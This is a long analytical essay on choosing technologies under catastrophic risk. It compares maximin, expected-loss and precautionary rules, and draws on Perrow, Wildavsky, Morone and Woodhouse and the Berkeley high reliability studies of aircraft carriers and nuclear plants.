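Suppose a country knows the probabilities and has to choose between two ways of generating electricity for the next fifty years. In this invented example, the first source harms nobody in ordinary use but has a 1 per cent chance, over the whole period, of an accident that kills 100,000 people. The second can't have a large accident, but its pollution kills 100 people every year.

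| | Deaths if the accident happens | Deaths if it does not | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident-prone source | 100,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Polluting source | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Someone who minimises expected loss multiplies each outcome by its probability and chooses the accident-prone source, which saves 4,000 lives on average. Someone who follows maximin compares only the worst outcomes and chooses the polluting source, because 5,000 deaths are fewer than 100,000.

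Maximin gives the same answer even if the chance of the accident falls from 1 per cent to one in a million. The country would then be accepting 5,000 certain deaths to avoid an accident-prone source that would cause a tenth of a death on average, which is very hard to defend.

Calculating expected loss requires a probability, which may be little more than a guess. In the invented case, the choice reverses if the chance of the accident is above 5 per cent, and an analyst working from a short record might be unable to tell 1 per cent from 10. Resources' *The Faustian Bargain*, an early article on the economics of nuclear fission, warned that analysts can put figures on fission's advantages much more easily than on its hazards, so the benefits may "seem more real".

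Some decision rules fall between the two. One is Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), which Stewart (2025) lists among several conservative rules in *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability*. A person using it takes the range of probabilities that the evidence allows, works out each option's expected loss at the worst end of that range, and picks the option with the lowest figure. If the evidence puts the chance of the accident between 0.1 and 3 per cent, the accident-prone source has a worst expected loss of 3,000 deaths, and the person still picks it. If the range runs up to 10 per cent, the figure is 10,000 and the person picks the polluting source. Better evidence can therefore change the choice, which it never does under plain maximin.

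*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) explores views that give worst cases more weight than their probability alone would, but not all the weight. In the invented case, someone would prefer the polluting source only if they treated the 1 per cent chance as if it were more than 5 per cent. A strongly risk-averse person might do that. If the chance were one in a million, they would have to multiply it by more than 50,000 to reach the same conclusion, and few people would call that reasonable caution.

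### When the worst case should decide

Philosophers who defend maximin rarely recommend it for every decision. John Rawls used it in his theory of justice and described the circumstances in which he thought it made sense. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, adapted them in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, he thought maximin plausible when four conditions hold:

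1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where a person pays a modest sum to rule out a ruinous loss. The invented choice between power sources does not qualify, because it comes with a stated probability and most people would care a great deal about saving 5,000 lives. Maximin's bad advice in that case therefore does not count against Gardiner's view.

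Perrow's chart has more in common with these conditions than with plain maximin. The comparison is not Perrow's own, since he published the chart more than twenty years before Gardiner's article and did not derive it from Rawls. High catastrophic potential corresponds to unacceptable outcomes, and cheap alternatives correspond to caring little about further gains, because a society with a good substitute gives up little by closing its reactors. Three Mile Island had made a worse accident a realistic prospect, and large reactors had not run long enough for anyone to estimate the odds reliably. If Perrow was right about solar power and safe coal, nuclear power met all four conditions when he wrote.

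The case has weakened since. The odds become better known with each year of operation. Perrow's chart doesn't show how well they are known, so a technology with a well-measured small risk could occupy the same place on it as one with a completely unknown risk. The condition about gains is even harder to meet, because the minimum that maximin guarantees must be acceptable. If closing reactors means burning coal that kills thousands of people a year, the guaranteed minimum includes those deaths.

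Maximin also fits nuclear weapons badly. Disarming may invite an attack, so keeping the weapons and giving them up could both end in disaster.

Perrow was also less strict than some of Gardiner's readers. The economist Jonathan Aldred interpreted the condition about gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can outweigh them. Perrow's chart allows benefits to outweigh even such outcomes when the alternatives are expensive enough.

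### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin irrational. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he argued that it would lead to "absurd decisions" and that people choosing under uncertainty should instead maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In his best-known example, a New Yorker has to choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. A follower of maximin has to take the bad job, however small the chance that the plane will crash.

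This example clearly does not meet Gardiner's conditions. Airlines have long accident records, so the odds are fairly well known, and the New Yorker cares very much about the better job.

Harsanyi's followers can still object that calling a threat "realistic" means judging it more likely than the threats to be ignored, which is already a rough estimate of probability. If people can make that estimate, they can presumably use it to compare the options too. I don't think Gardiner's conditions fully escape this objection, but it is weaker than it seems, because a person may be confident that a reactor accident is likelier than an invasion from Mars and still have no idea whether its chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Γ-maximin suits that state of knowledge better than a single invented probability or none at all.

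### Whether precaution forbids everything

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every option carries some risk of serious harm. A country that rejects nuclear power for fear of a meltdown may burn more coal, which kills people and warms the climate. If a possible serious harm is enough to forbid an activity, the principle forbids reactors, coal plants and going without electricity. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice the dangers that come easily to mind and neglect those of the alternative.

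Sunstein's objection works against a flat prohibition but not against a comparative rule such as maximin, which can always rank the options, even when all of them are dangerous. Nor does it apply to the Rio Declaration, which forbids nothing and only rejects one excuse for delay. *Reconstructing Precaution, Deconstructing Misconceptions* (2011) attributes much of the confusion in this debate to the number of different definitions. Sunstein accepted a narrower principle against catastrophic risks.

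Perrow's chart is comparative, but his later statement that some systems are "just too dangerous to exist" is an absolute prohibition, and Sunstein's objection applies fully to it.

Cautious people can still disagree after comparing the options, because they can compare them in different ways. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, fail to save it, or prove unnecessary, but in every case it would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson gave the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to the animals a value of −5.

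| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin the right choice is to do nothing, since −12 is better than −17. Another cautious rule, minimax regret, compares each choice with the best one in the same circumstances and selects the choice with the smallest maximum shortfall. Adding the chemical could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by at most 7, so under this rule the right choice is to add it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson thought maximin the properly precautionary rule, while Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits forgone.

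*There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single rule can capture precaution, citing the variety of precautionary practices in navigation. That seems right as a description of how careful people behave. The argument also means that a government can't justify abandoning a technology just by calling the decision precautionary, and has to explain which harms it compared and why it weighted them as it did.

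### People who never agreed to the risk

Expected loss measures how many deaths to expect, regardless of who dies. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the dispute over maximin to a moral disagreement about this kind of question. Rawls and Harsanyi both imagined people choosing principles for a society without knowing their own place in it. Harsanyi gave them an equal chance of being anyone, which leads them to add up everyone's welfare impersonally. Rawls gave them no probabilities, to model autonomy and reciprocity. If Moehler is right, we can't use mathematics to decide which of them to follow.

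The difference matters when choosing between power sources. Suppose a million people live near the accident-prone source and an accident would kill 100,000 of them, while the other source's pollution spreads evenly over 100 million people. Over fifty years, each neighbour has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying in the accident, and each person breathing the pollution has a 0.005 per cent chance of dying from it. The accident-prone source causes a fifth as many expected deaths, but each of its neighbours bears twenty times the risk. They can fairly ask why they should bear this risk so that everyone else has cleaner air.

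In *Risk and Rationality*, the American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1991) took complaints like this seriously. She set aside hazards that people can avoid, such as diet drinks, and concentrated on those that society imposes. She described activists who compared such hazards to a war fought without the people's "free, informed consent", and industry spokesmen who blamed the opposition on ignorance and paranoia. Her own position was between the two. She thought that many people knew little science but were often more rational about imposed risks than experts and governments recognised.

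She particularly objected to the assumption that people's aversion to a hazard should be proportional to its probability of killing them. She argued that other things also matter, including whether the risk is fairly distributed. She cited a poll in which only 10 to 12 per cent of Americans said they would willingly live within a mile of a nuclear plant or a hazardous waste facility. Companies that build such facilities in populated areas are therefore likely to impose them on many people who would have refused.

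But coal smoke also kills people who never consented to the risk, so the lack of consent is no reason to choose one power source over the other. If a risk needed the agreement of everyone exposed to it, one objector could stop a power station, an airport or a road, and society would face Sunstein's problem again. The neighbours can reasonably demand a say in the decision, compensation, and the means to move away. These would make the accident-prone source fairer but no safer. Accepting payment is imperfect evidence of consent, though, since people with little money may accept dangers that others would refuse.

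Perrow gave future generations special weight because they can't vote, negotiate or move away. But they too have interests both for and against abandoning nuclear power, since radioactive waste and contaminated land would harm them, and so would the warming caused by coal.

It is also hard to say how a policy wrongs future people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community that buries nuclear waste so that its members can live better. Centuries later an earthquake releases radiation and kills thousands of people. The policy had also changed who met whom and when they had children, so these victims would never have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, they can't complain that it made them worse off. Parfit still thought the policy wrong, and most people agree. The duty to future people must therefore include some concern for whoever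 turns out to be alive, whether or not the policy made those particular people worse off than they would have been.

### If the worst case is human extinction

Perrow's estimates of catastrophe went no higher than millions of deaths. Parfit argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 per cent of humanity, because the survivors of the lesser disaster could rebuild and human history could continue for a very long time. People who think morality concerns only those who exist, or will exist anyway, see a smaller gap. For them extinction is about eight billion deaths, which is 80,000 times the number killed by the accident in the invented case.

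People also cannot learn about the risk of extinction in the usual ways. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended taking risks partly because societies learn from their errors, but nobody would be left to learn from an error that caused extinction. Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence of safety, because anyone who examines the record must belong to a species that has survived.

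Repeated risks are especially dangerous because they accumulate. At a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per year, humanity has about a 10 per cent chance of dying out within a century and a 63 per cent chance within a thousand years. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*, an essay on the website of the philosopher Rupert Read, uses this kind of reasoning against the "proactionary" view that humanity should court risk. It concludes that ruin becomes "a racing certainty" if people continue to take risky actions. This is correct if they keep taking gambles with a fixed chance of ruin, but it does not follow for a single gamble or for risks that shrink quickly enough over time.

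With stakes this large, minimising expected loss no longer favours taking the risk. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, more than the polluting source causes in fifty years. If the loss also includes 10 million billion future people, an invented figure but not an unusual one in this literature, a chance of one in two trillion gives as many expected deaths as those fifty years of pollution. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, yet on this reckoning nearly every important choice would depend on them. Anyone able to describe a remote path to extinction could demand almost any sacrifice to block it.

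One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Shrader-Frechette attributes a rule of this kind to the engineers Chauncey Starr and Christopher Whipple, though they were discussing ordinary hazards. But small risks add up. If society ignores every risk below one in a million, it could accept 10,000 activities that each have a one-in-two-million chance of causing extinction, for a combined risk of about 0.5 per cent. A threshold would have to apply to the combined risk, which requires estimating even the smallest risks.

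A better response is to ask for evidence that the path to catastrophe exists. The philosopher David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle calls for "reasonable measures" against plausible and serious threats. He required scientific arguments that a threat was plausible, such as its coherence with accepted theory or an analogy with past events, but he did not require it to be probable. This test excludes many invented disasters, including invented ones in which the precaution itself destroys humanity. Deciding how much to sacrifice once a threat passes the test still requires at least a rough range of probabilities.

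Nuclear power doesn't raise this problem, because there is no credible account of how a reactor accident could kill everyone. Nuclear weapons might, if a false alarm started a war large enough to ruin harvests around the world, although many researchers expect some people would survive even that. Whether disarming would lower the risk of extinction depends on how much it reduces the chance of an accidental war and how much it raises the chance of an attack, and we can't work out either amount from the fact that accidents are inevitable.

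## Whether learning from error is safer than refusing: Wildavsky, Morone and Woodhouse

Aaron Wildavsky, who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that refusing a technology was often more dangerous than trying it, though refusal is often the cautious option under rules such as maximin. He believed that societies become safer by trying new things, getting some of them wrong and recovering.

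Wildavsky (1979) was already defending this view four days after the Three Mile Island accident began. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, he complained that opponents of nuclear power wanted a rule of "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything without a guarantee that it will do no harm. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Nine years later, he turned the complaint into a general theory in *Searching for Safety*.

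### Why Wildavsky thought risk makes people safer

The theory starts from the claim that benefits and dangers usually come in the same objects and activities, so nobody can keep one and ban the other. Wildavsky called this the "axiom of connectedness", according to Short's (1990) review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*. One example he liked, retold in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, is that some joggers die of heart attacks while running, yet joggers are less likely to die of heart disease than people who don't exercise. In a radio interview with Phillips, titled *Aaron Wildavsky*, he added that chlorine in drinking water forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, but also protects people from illnesses that untreated water would give them. A rule against adding any carcinogen to water would therefore make people less safe.

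Wildavsky also thought people were very bad at foreseeing harm. He told Phillips that he had looked for predictions of the important developments of his lifetime, such as the computer revolution, nuclear warfare and feminism, and had found none. If forecasts are that poor, a government that tries to prevent every danger will spend much of its money on dangers that never arrive and have less left for the ones that do. He pointed out that nobody had prepared for AIDS, but the biotechnology industry helped greatly to fight it. He exaggerated how badly prediction fails, since physicists warned the American government about atomic bombs in 1939, six years before the first one exploded.

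People can use wealth and knowledge for almost any purpose, so both protect against dangers nobody has identified. A technology that makes a society richer may therefore save lives even if it also causes accidents, and banning it may lead to deaths that no one will ever connect with the ban.

Learning from error still requires somebody to take the risks. Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" holds that a system can stay stable only if its parts are free to take risks and fail. He applied it to governments that rescue large firms, arguing that an economy in which no big firm can fail adapts badly to change.

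He described a choice between two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, as when a government forbids a drug until its maker has proved it safe. Resilience, in a definition that Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* quotes from the book, is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". A drug industry that can quickly develop a treatment for a new disease makes a society more resilient.

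Short reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can both predict a change well and know what to do about it.

| | People know little about what to do | People know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Change is easy to predict** | More resilience, less anticipation | Anticipation |
| **Change is hard to predict** | Resilience | More resilience, less anticipation |

He gave public-health measures as an example of justified anticipation, provided they do no more harm than they prevent. In the 1979 letter he also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because a country that relies on one source can't easily respond when something goes wrong with it. So his principles could support restricting nuclear power, though not abandoning it.

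The table leaves out how bad the harm could be, which is a serious gap. A danger that people barely understand but that could ruin them falls in the bottom left cell, where the advice is to rely on recovering afterwards. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but a government can't decide when to do so from predictability and know-how alone.

He also argued that because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep appearing, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thought this went too far. Many of the "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only recently discovered, and governments had helped to improve health by monitoring it, which is a form of anticipation. The argument also has a logical problem, because even if new technologies together save more lives than they take, a few of them could do far more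 harm than good, and Perrow wanted to abandon only a few.

### Whether more wealth still buys more health

The historical link between wealth and health is strong. In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) observed that between 1870 and 1970 every rise in industrialisation and wealth, "except possibly at the highest levels", came with a rise in safety from accidents and disease. In a second article with the same title, Wildavsky (1981) cited British data showing that people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age.

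According to Hidden Cove, he also noted that the Los Angeles earthquake of 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, the next year killed tens of thousands. Most estimates for Managua are lower, at several thousand, but the contrast is still large. The comparison is only partly evidence for resilience, though, because California had required builders to allow for earthquakes since the 1930s. Wealth helped pay for the stronger buildings, but a building code is a form of anticipation.

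Katzman (1988), in a review also titled *Searching for Safety*, accepted that wealth and health are linked on average but doubted that people in an already rich country would become healthier as it grew richer. He noted that the United States had a higher infant death rate than most industrial nations, and that people in Utah lived much longer than people in richer Nevada. He thought a major reason was the way rich people live, with stress, too little exercise, and too much alcohol and rich food. Wildavsky had partly conceded the point with the phrase "except possibly at the highest levels".

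In a later encyclopedia entry on the website Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky wrote that "a little richer is a lot safer". But they supported this partly by comparing rich countries with poor and communist ones, which does not address Katzman's argument.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a ban saves 20 lives a year and costs the country $1 billion a year. If the country loses one life for every $20 million of lost income, the ban causes 50 deaths a year and does more harm than good. If the country is rich enough to lose only one life for every $200 million, the ban causes 5 deaths and saves 15 lives on balance. Wildavsky's argument is therefore strongest in poor countries and against expensive bans that prevent little harm.

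It is also unclear whether free markets made the rich countries safe, as Wildavsky believed. Short cited research by the sociologist William Ogburn, who found that technological development did more than private ownership to raise living standards. Byrne and Martinez (1989) went further in *Ghastly Science*, calling it a "capitalist myth" that any society can become safe by copying Western institutions.

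### Safety measures that interfere with one another

Wildavsky came closest to Perrow's view in his work on nuclear regulation. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, Nichols and Wildavsky (1987) argued that adding safety devices to a reactor can make it less safe, because each device interacts with other parts of the plant. Much of their evidence came from talking to the regulator's staff.

Earthquake protection was one of their main examples. To protect pipes, regulators had required more and more "snubbers", devices that anchor a pipe to the building and damp its vibration. One inspector told them, "Four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000 snubbers." Snubbers can fail, and workers who remove them for inspection may put them back misaligned. Snubbers also make the piping more rigid. This adds to the stress on it whenever the reactor's temperature changes by hundreds of degrees during startup or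 shutdown, which happens far more often than an earthquake.

A dispute over the Vermont nuclear plant concerned hydrogen, which can burn or explode inside the containment building during an accident. The regulator's staff wanted the utility to fill the building with an inert gas such as nitrogen when the reactor was running at high power, because hydrogen can't burn without oxygen. The utility objected that workers would need breathing apparatus in hot, cramped spaces full of equipment that could snag their air lines. It argued that they would therefore inspect the plant less often and might miss the fault that started an accident.

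Even testing can do harm. The owner of the St. Lucie plant in Florida proposed to start its emergency diesel generators whenever the power grid was on alert, to check that they worked. The regulator's staff decided against requiring this, because running the engines without a load might make them fail in a real emergency. At Chernobyl, operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could supply emergency power, and had disabled several safety systems to do it.

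This is very close to Perrow's view of redundancy, although the article never mentions him. Nichols and Wildavsky wrote that plants were becoming harder to understand and that the risk of unanticipated interactions was rising, which is what Perrow meant by interactive complexity. They reached a different conclusion because they blamed the method of regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission prescribed individual parts in great detail, sometimes down to how many times a worker should turn a screw. A section chief who had inspected two construction sites with 7,500 workers said he could not have looked at 1 per cent of the work. Nichols and Wildavsky wanted less detailed specification, more general performance standards, and more study of how each part affects the safety of the whole plant.

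That is good advice about snubbers, because engineers can measure the stress on a pipe and take some of the devices out again. But a regulator can't enforce a performance standard without measuring performance, and Nichols and Wildavsky admitted that nobody knew how safe the plants were. A regulator can't check a limit of one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years by waiting for meltdowns. Nichols and Wildavsky's examples show that engineers can remove some dangerous interactions, but Perrow was concerned about the ones they have not found.

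Wildavsky accepted that back-up parts reduce risk only if they fail independently, a condition that helps Perrow's argument. Short called this condition critical and cited Perrow's theory as the reason. The rule of sacrifice has the same weakness, because a part's failure can benefit the whole only if it doesn't cause the whole to fail.

### Why Morone and Woodhouse credited more than luck

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) examined the record of American regulation to learn why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite decades of warnings. Joseph Morone worked at General Electric and Edward Woodhouse taught at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. They had assumed that regulators had done their job badly, but found what they called a "surprisingly intelligent process".

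Morone and Woodhouse studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA (gene splicing), threats to the ozone layer, and the greenhouse effect. They identified five strategies across these cases.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Protect against the worst outcomes | Putting reactors inside containment buildings |
| Err on the side of caution | Designing those buildings for the worst credible accident |
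| Test the risks | Simulating worst cases of gene splicing in the laboratory |
| Learn from experience | Changing control panels and operator training after Three Mile Island |
| Set priorities | Choosing a few chemicals each year for further testing |

No case used all five fully, but together they form a sequence. Regulators first limit the damage an error could do, so that people can go ahead and learn, then tighten or relax the limits as evidence comes in. Gene splicing came closest to the ideal. After a pause in the research, the National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest, then lifted most of these rules as tests and experience proved reassuring.

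Nuclear regulators moved in the opposite direction. Until the mid-1960s they relied mainly on containment to hold whatever a damaged reactor released. As reactors grew, engineers could no longer guarantee that containment would work, so regulators had to concentrate on preventing errors from leading to a meltdown. Prevention requires considering every serious possibility, which Perrow thought nobody could do. Morone and Woodhouse agreed with him that errors are unavoidable in nearly all complex technologies.

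Morone and Woodhouse attributed the good record partly to luck and partly to the possibility that some harms had yet to emerge. Their case that regulation also mattered depends on histories in which somebody noticed an error and regulators corrected it. These histories are good evidence that regulators learned, but weaker evidence that they averted catastrophes, because nobody knows what would have happened without the corrections, and the study did not compare the United States with countries that regulated differently.

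The clean record also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. It excludes Bhopal because the accident happened in India, although an American company controlled the plant. Morone and Woodhouse were concerned with threats that could kill thousands of people a year, and asbestos was probably killing that many Americans by the 1980s. They noted that persuasive evidence against asbestos had taken more than 25 years to accumulate.

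### What trial and error needs

According to Morone and Woodhouse, trial and error works well when the effects of errors are bearable and people learn of them clearly and fairly soon. They also worried about errors that nobody can reverse, such as the extinction of a species, so errors have to be correctable too.

A simple formula shows how these conditions combine. Suppose a technology kills h people a year, it takes n years for anyone to recognise the harm and a further years to stop the activity, and the effects last p years after that. The total number of deaths is about:

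h × (n + a + p)

A hypothetical product that kills 1,000 people a year would kill 2,000 in total if society took one year to recognise the harm and another to end it, with no lasting effects. It would kill 85,000 if recognition took 25 years, a ban took ten more and the effects lasted another 50. Morone and Woodhouse reported a real delay of about 25 years before persuasive evidence emerged against the insecticide DDT.

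The harm early orchard sprays did to bees met all three conditions. Soon after American farmers began using inorganic insecticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Orchard owners took an interest because they needed bees to pollinate their trees. When entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting and sprayed the tree as usual, a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming, and farmers quickly followed the advice. They kept the benefits of spraying and only had to delay it briefly.

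The same sprays did much worse damage to the soil. Some farmers warned of this early on, but the chemicals became popular because crop yields rose. By the 1920s some orchard soils contained 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural level, and newly planted trees struggled to survive. Farmers could stop spraying, but the arsenic stayed in the ground. The safety of trial and error therefore depends on the particular harm as well as on the technology, and a regulator who is fixing a quick harm may not know about a slow one.

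Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, fall far short of the conditions. They destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Skin cancer can take decades to develop, and no doctor could trace a particular case to CFCs. Banning the gases after cancer rates had risen would not have solved the problem quickly, because the most common CFCs stay in the air for fifty to a hundred years. The damage is also global, so no country can correct it alone.

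In this case anticipation worked better. In 1974 two scientists, relying on theory, warned of the danger, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans without direct evidence of harm. The theory was a poor guide to the size of the problem, though. Morone and Woodhouse thought the damage might prove somewhat smaller than experts had first expected, but in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that no model had predicted. Wildavsky's scheme could have allowed the ban, since scientists could predict the harm and knew how to reduce it, but he would have had to trust a kind of forecast he thought usually failed.

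Nuclear power is an intermediate case. A country can survive a reactor accident and will usually notice it quickly, but contaminated land may stay unusable for decades. How much engineers can learn from each accident is also disputed. Perrow expected the next system accident to involve a new combination of failures, so fixing the last one would not prevent it. Yet one improvement can help with many combinations. For example, an indicator that shows whether a valve has actually closed is useful whatever made the valve stick. Engineers can also learn from less serious failures, as Babcock & Wilcox could have done from the failure at Davis-Besse.

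Learning from these errors does not compensate the people they hurt. Short objected that Wildavsky counted total benefits and harms but paid little attention to who received them. A company may keep the profits from a trial while its neighbours are harmed by an accident. Courts can reduce this unfairness by making companies pay the people they injure. Katzman considered such compensation a form of resilience and was surprised that Wildavsky criticised American liability law so strongly. Wildavsky thought courts had made companies liable too readily, which wasted money on insurance and discouraged new products. Short also doubted that companies would put long-term safety ahead of short-term profit, as Wildavsky's strategy requires.

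When a technology does not suit trial and error, Morone and Woodhouse recommended changing the circumstances until it does. If errors could be severe, people should first limit the damage an error could do. If results will arrive too late, they can try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did when it needed enriched uranium for the atomic bomb. Governments could keep nuclear power but make an accident easier to survive by limiting the size of reactors, their number or where companies build them.

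This is more useful than a general preference for daring or caution, but it has limits. Nobody can contain damage to the ozone layer or the climate, or run a realistic test on the whole atmosphere. Morone and Woodhouse also listed prohibition among their protective measures, describing it as the safest and most expensive. Their approach therefore allows Perrow's policy of abandonment when no cheaper measure can make the errors survivable.

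## Whether well-run organisations escape the problem: field and archive studies

Some organisations can't rely on trial and error, because their first serious error could be a disaster. In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that a few such organisations were doing much better than Perrow's theory suggested. The group's founders were Todd La Porte, a political scientist; Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist; and Karlene Roberts, who studied behaviour in organisations. Most earlier research had started from accidents, but the Berkeley group wanted to know how hazardous organisations worked on ordinary days.

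Their findings became the basis of high reliability theory. If the theory is right, an organisation can combine central control with local freedom, which Perrow thought impossible, and the first premise of his case for abandonment is false.

### Three years with the carriers

The group began with three organisations: the American air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and flight operations on the nuclear-powered aircraft carriers *Enterprise* and *Carl Vinson* (Bourrier, 2011, *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*). The group later added the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon.

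Three senior researchers followed the two carriers over three years, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned from the tower how to launch and recover aircraft. They entered their notes into computers every few hours when the ship's pace allowed. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use early on because the researchers did not yet know enough about the work to ask the right questions.

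An aircraft lands on a carrier by catching a hook on one of four cables stretched across the deck. Each cable has an engine below deck that absorbs the pull, and the crew must set the engine for the weight of the incoming aircraft. The hook can tear out if the setting is too heavy, and the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck if it is too light. Teams in separate compartments set the four engines by hand, two other stations repeat the settings, and up to a dozen people listen for mistakes.

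Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported that the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* had its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987. Those landings had required about a million settings of the arresting-gear engines, and no recorded setting error had cost an aircraft. For the whole fleet, they estimated about one uncorrected error with serious consequences per million settings. The record is impressive, but the Navy did not document errors corrected in time, so nobody could say how often the cross-checks had prevented an accident.

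The crews managed this even though they were young and turned over almost completely every forty months. Constant training made up for much of the lost experience. Nearly everyone aboard was teaching one job while learning another, and long-serving chief petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship. Many people could do several jobs, so they could take over if a colleague or a whole unit failed.

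Later writers added another good practice, paying attention to small failures. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an article on the blog Understanding Society, summarises the advice of Karl Weick, who worked with the Berkeley group, and Kathleen Sutcliffe. They urged managers to look for weak signals of trouble, to welcome bad news and not to assume that an odd event was just a familiar, harmless one. The article suggests that NASA's managers made this assumption before the shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003. They dismissed evidence that foam had struck it during lift-off, because debris had struck the shuttle on many earlier flights.

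### Who decides when there is no time

The Berkeley researchers found that decisions on the carriers followed rank in routine work. When operations sped up or something went wrong, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, while senior officers watched and stepped in only if they saw a mistake coming.

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to stop flight operations if he saw a danger, without asking anyone first. Superiors might criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not punish sailors who turned out to be wrong, and they often publicly congratulated those who were right.

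This answers part of Perrow's dilemma about central control and local freedom. The Navy exercises much of its central control beforehand, through training and shared rules, so that people who decide alone still act as their colleagues expect. Perrow had treated control and freedom as permanent features of an organisation, but on the carriers one crew can switch between them within minutes.

But a sailor who sees a loose bomb on the deck knows that landings should stop. The operators at Three Mile Island already had the authority to act, but they had no way of knowing whether the reactor needed more water or less. Handing a decision to the person who knows most helps little when nobody in the room understands what is happening. The carriers' practices therefore deal with tight coupling better than with the kind of complexity that worried Perrow most.

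It's also doubtful that all the Berkeley organisations belonged in the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart. He already thought air traffic control had become less complex and less tightly coupled. Rochlin and his colleagues themselves noted that controllers stayed well within the limits of safety, for instance by keeping aircraft five miles apart. This spacing gives everyone time to correct a mistake, which makes the system more loosely coupled.

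Diablo Canyon is a better test, since Perrow would have put any nuclear plant in that corner. Its two reactors have run since the mid-1980s without a serious accident. That is only about 80 reactor-years, too few to distinguish a plant with one serious accident per 100 reactor-years from a plant with one per 100,000.

### Reliable units in less reliable organisations

The Berkeley group chose its organisations because they seemed to be succeeding. Roberts concedes that most research of this kind still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers pick cases by the result they want to explain. If they study only successful organisations and find constant training in all of them, they can't tell whether training caused the success, because unsuccessful organisations may train just as much. A field study can show how people prevent accidents from day to day, but the group had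 no failing aircraft carriers to compare with its successful ones.

She also admits that the group studied parts of organisations rather than the whole. In 1985, while the group was studying flight operations on the *Enterprise*, the ship ran onto Bishop Rock off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues mention the grounding only in an endnote, where they suggest that a demanding exercise, which combined two that were usually held separately, may have contributed. Pacific Gas and Electric, whose electricity operations the group admired, also ran a gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010, killing eight people.

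Good habits can also disappear quickly. In 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese training ship off Hawaii and sank it, killing nine people. The newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF 2003) partly blamed crew members who failed to question their commander, though their job descriptions required them to. It judged that the submarine had gone from a highly reliable organisation to an unreliable one within hours.

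Safe operation also depends on money and time at sea. To save money, the Navy had cut two weeks from the training before deployment on one carrier the Berkeley team followed. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment increase. They also expected the balance between safety and effectiveness to shift in wartime. The carrier *Harry S. Truman* lost three fighters in less than five months during operations against Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024 and 2025. An American cruiser shot one down by mistake, another fell overboard while the crew was towing it, and the third went over the side after the arresting gear failed to stop it.

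The Navy had learned many of its good practices from disasters. A fire on the carrier *Forrestal* killed 134 men in 1967, and another on the *Enterprise* killed 28 two years later. Rochlin and his colleagues called the Navy's written guidelines a "book of historical errors". This kind of learning depends on surviving the errors, so a country can't rely on it to prevent nuclear war.

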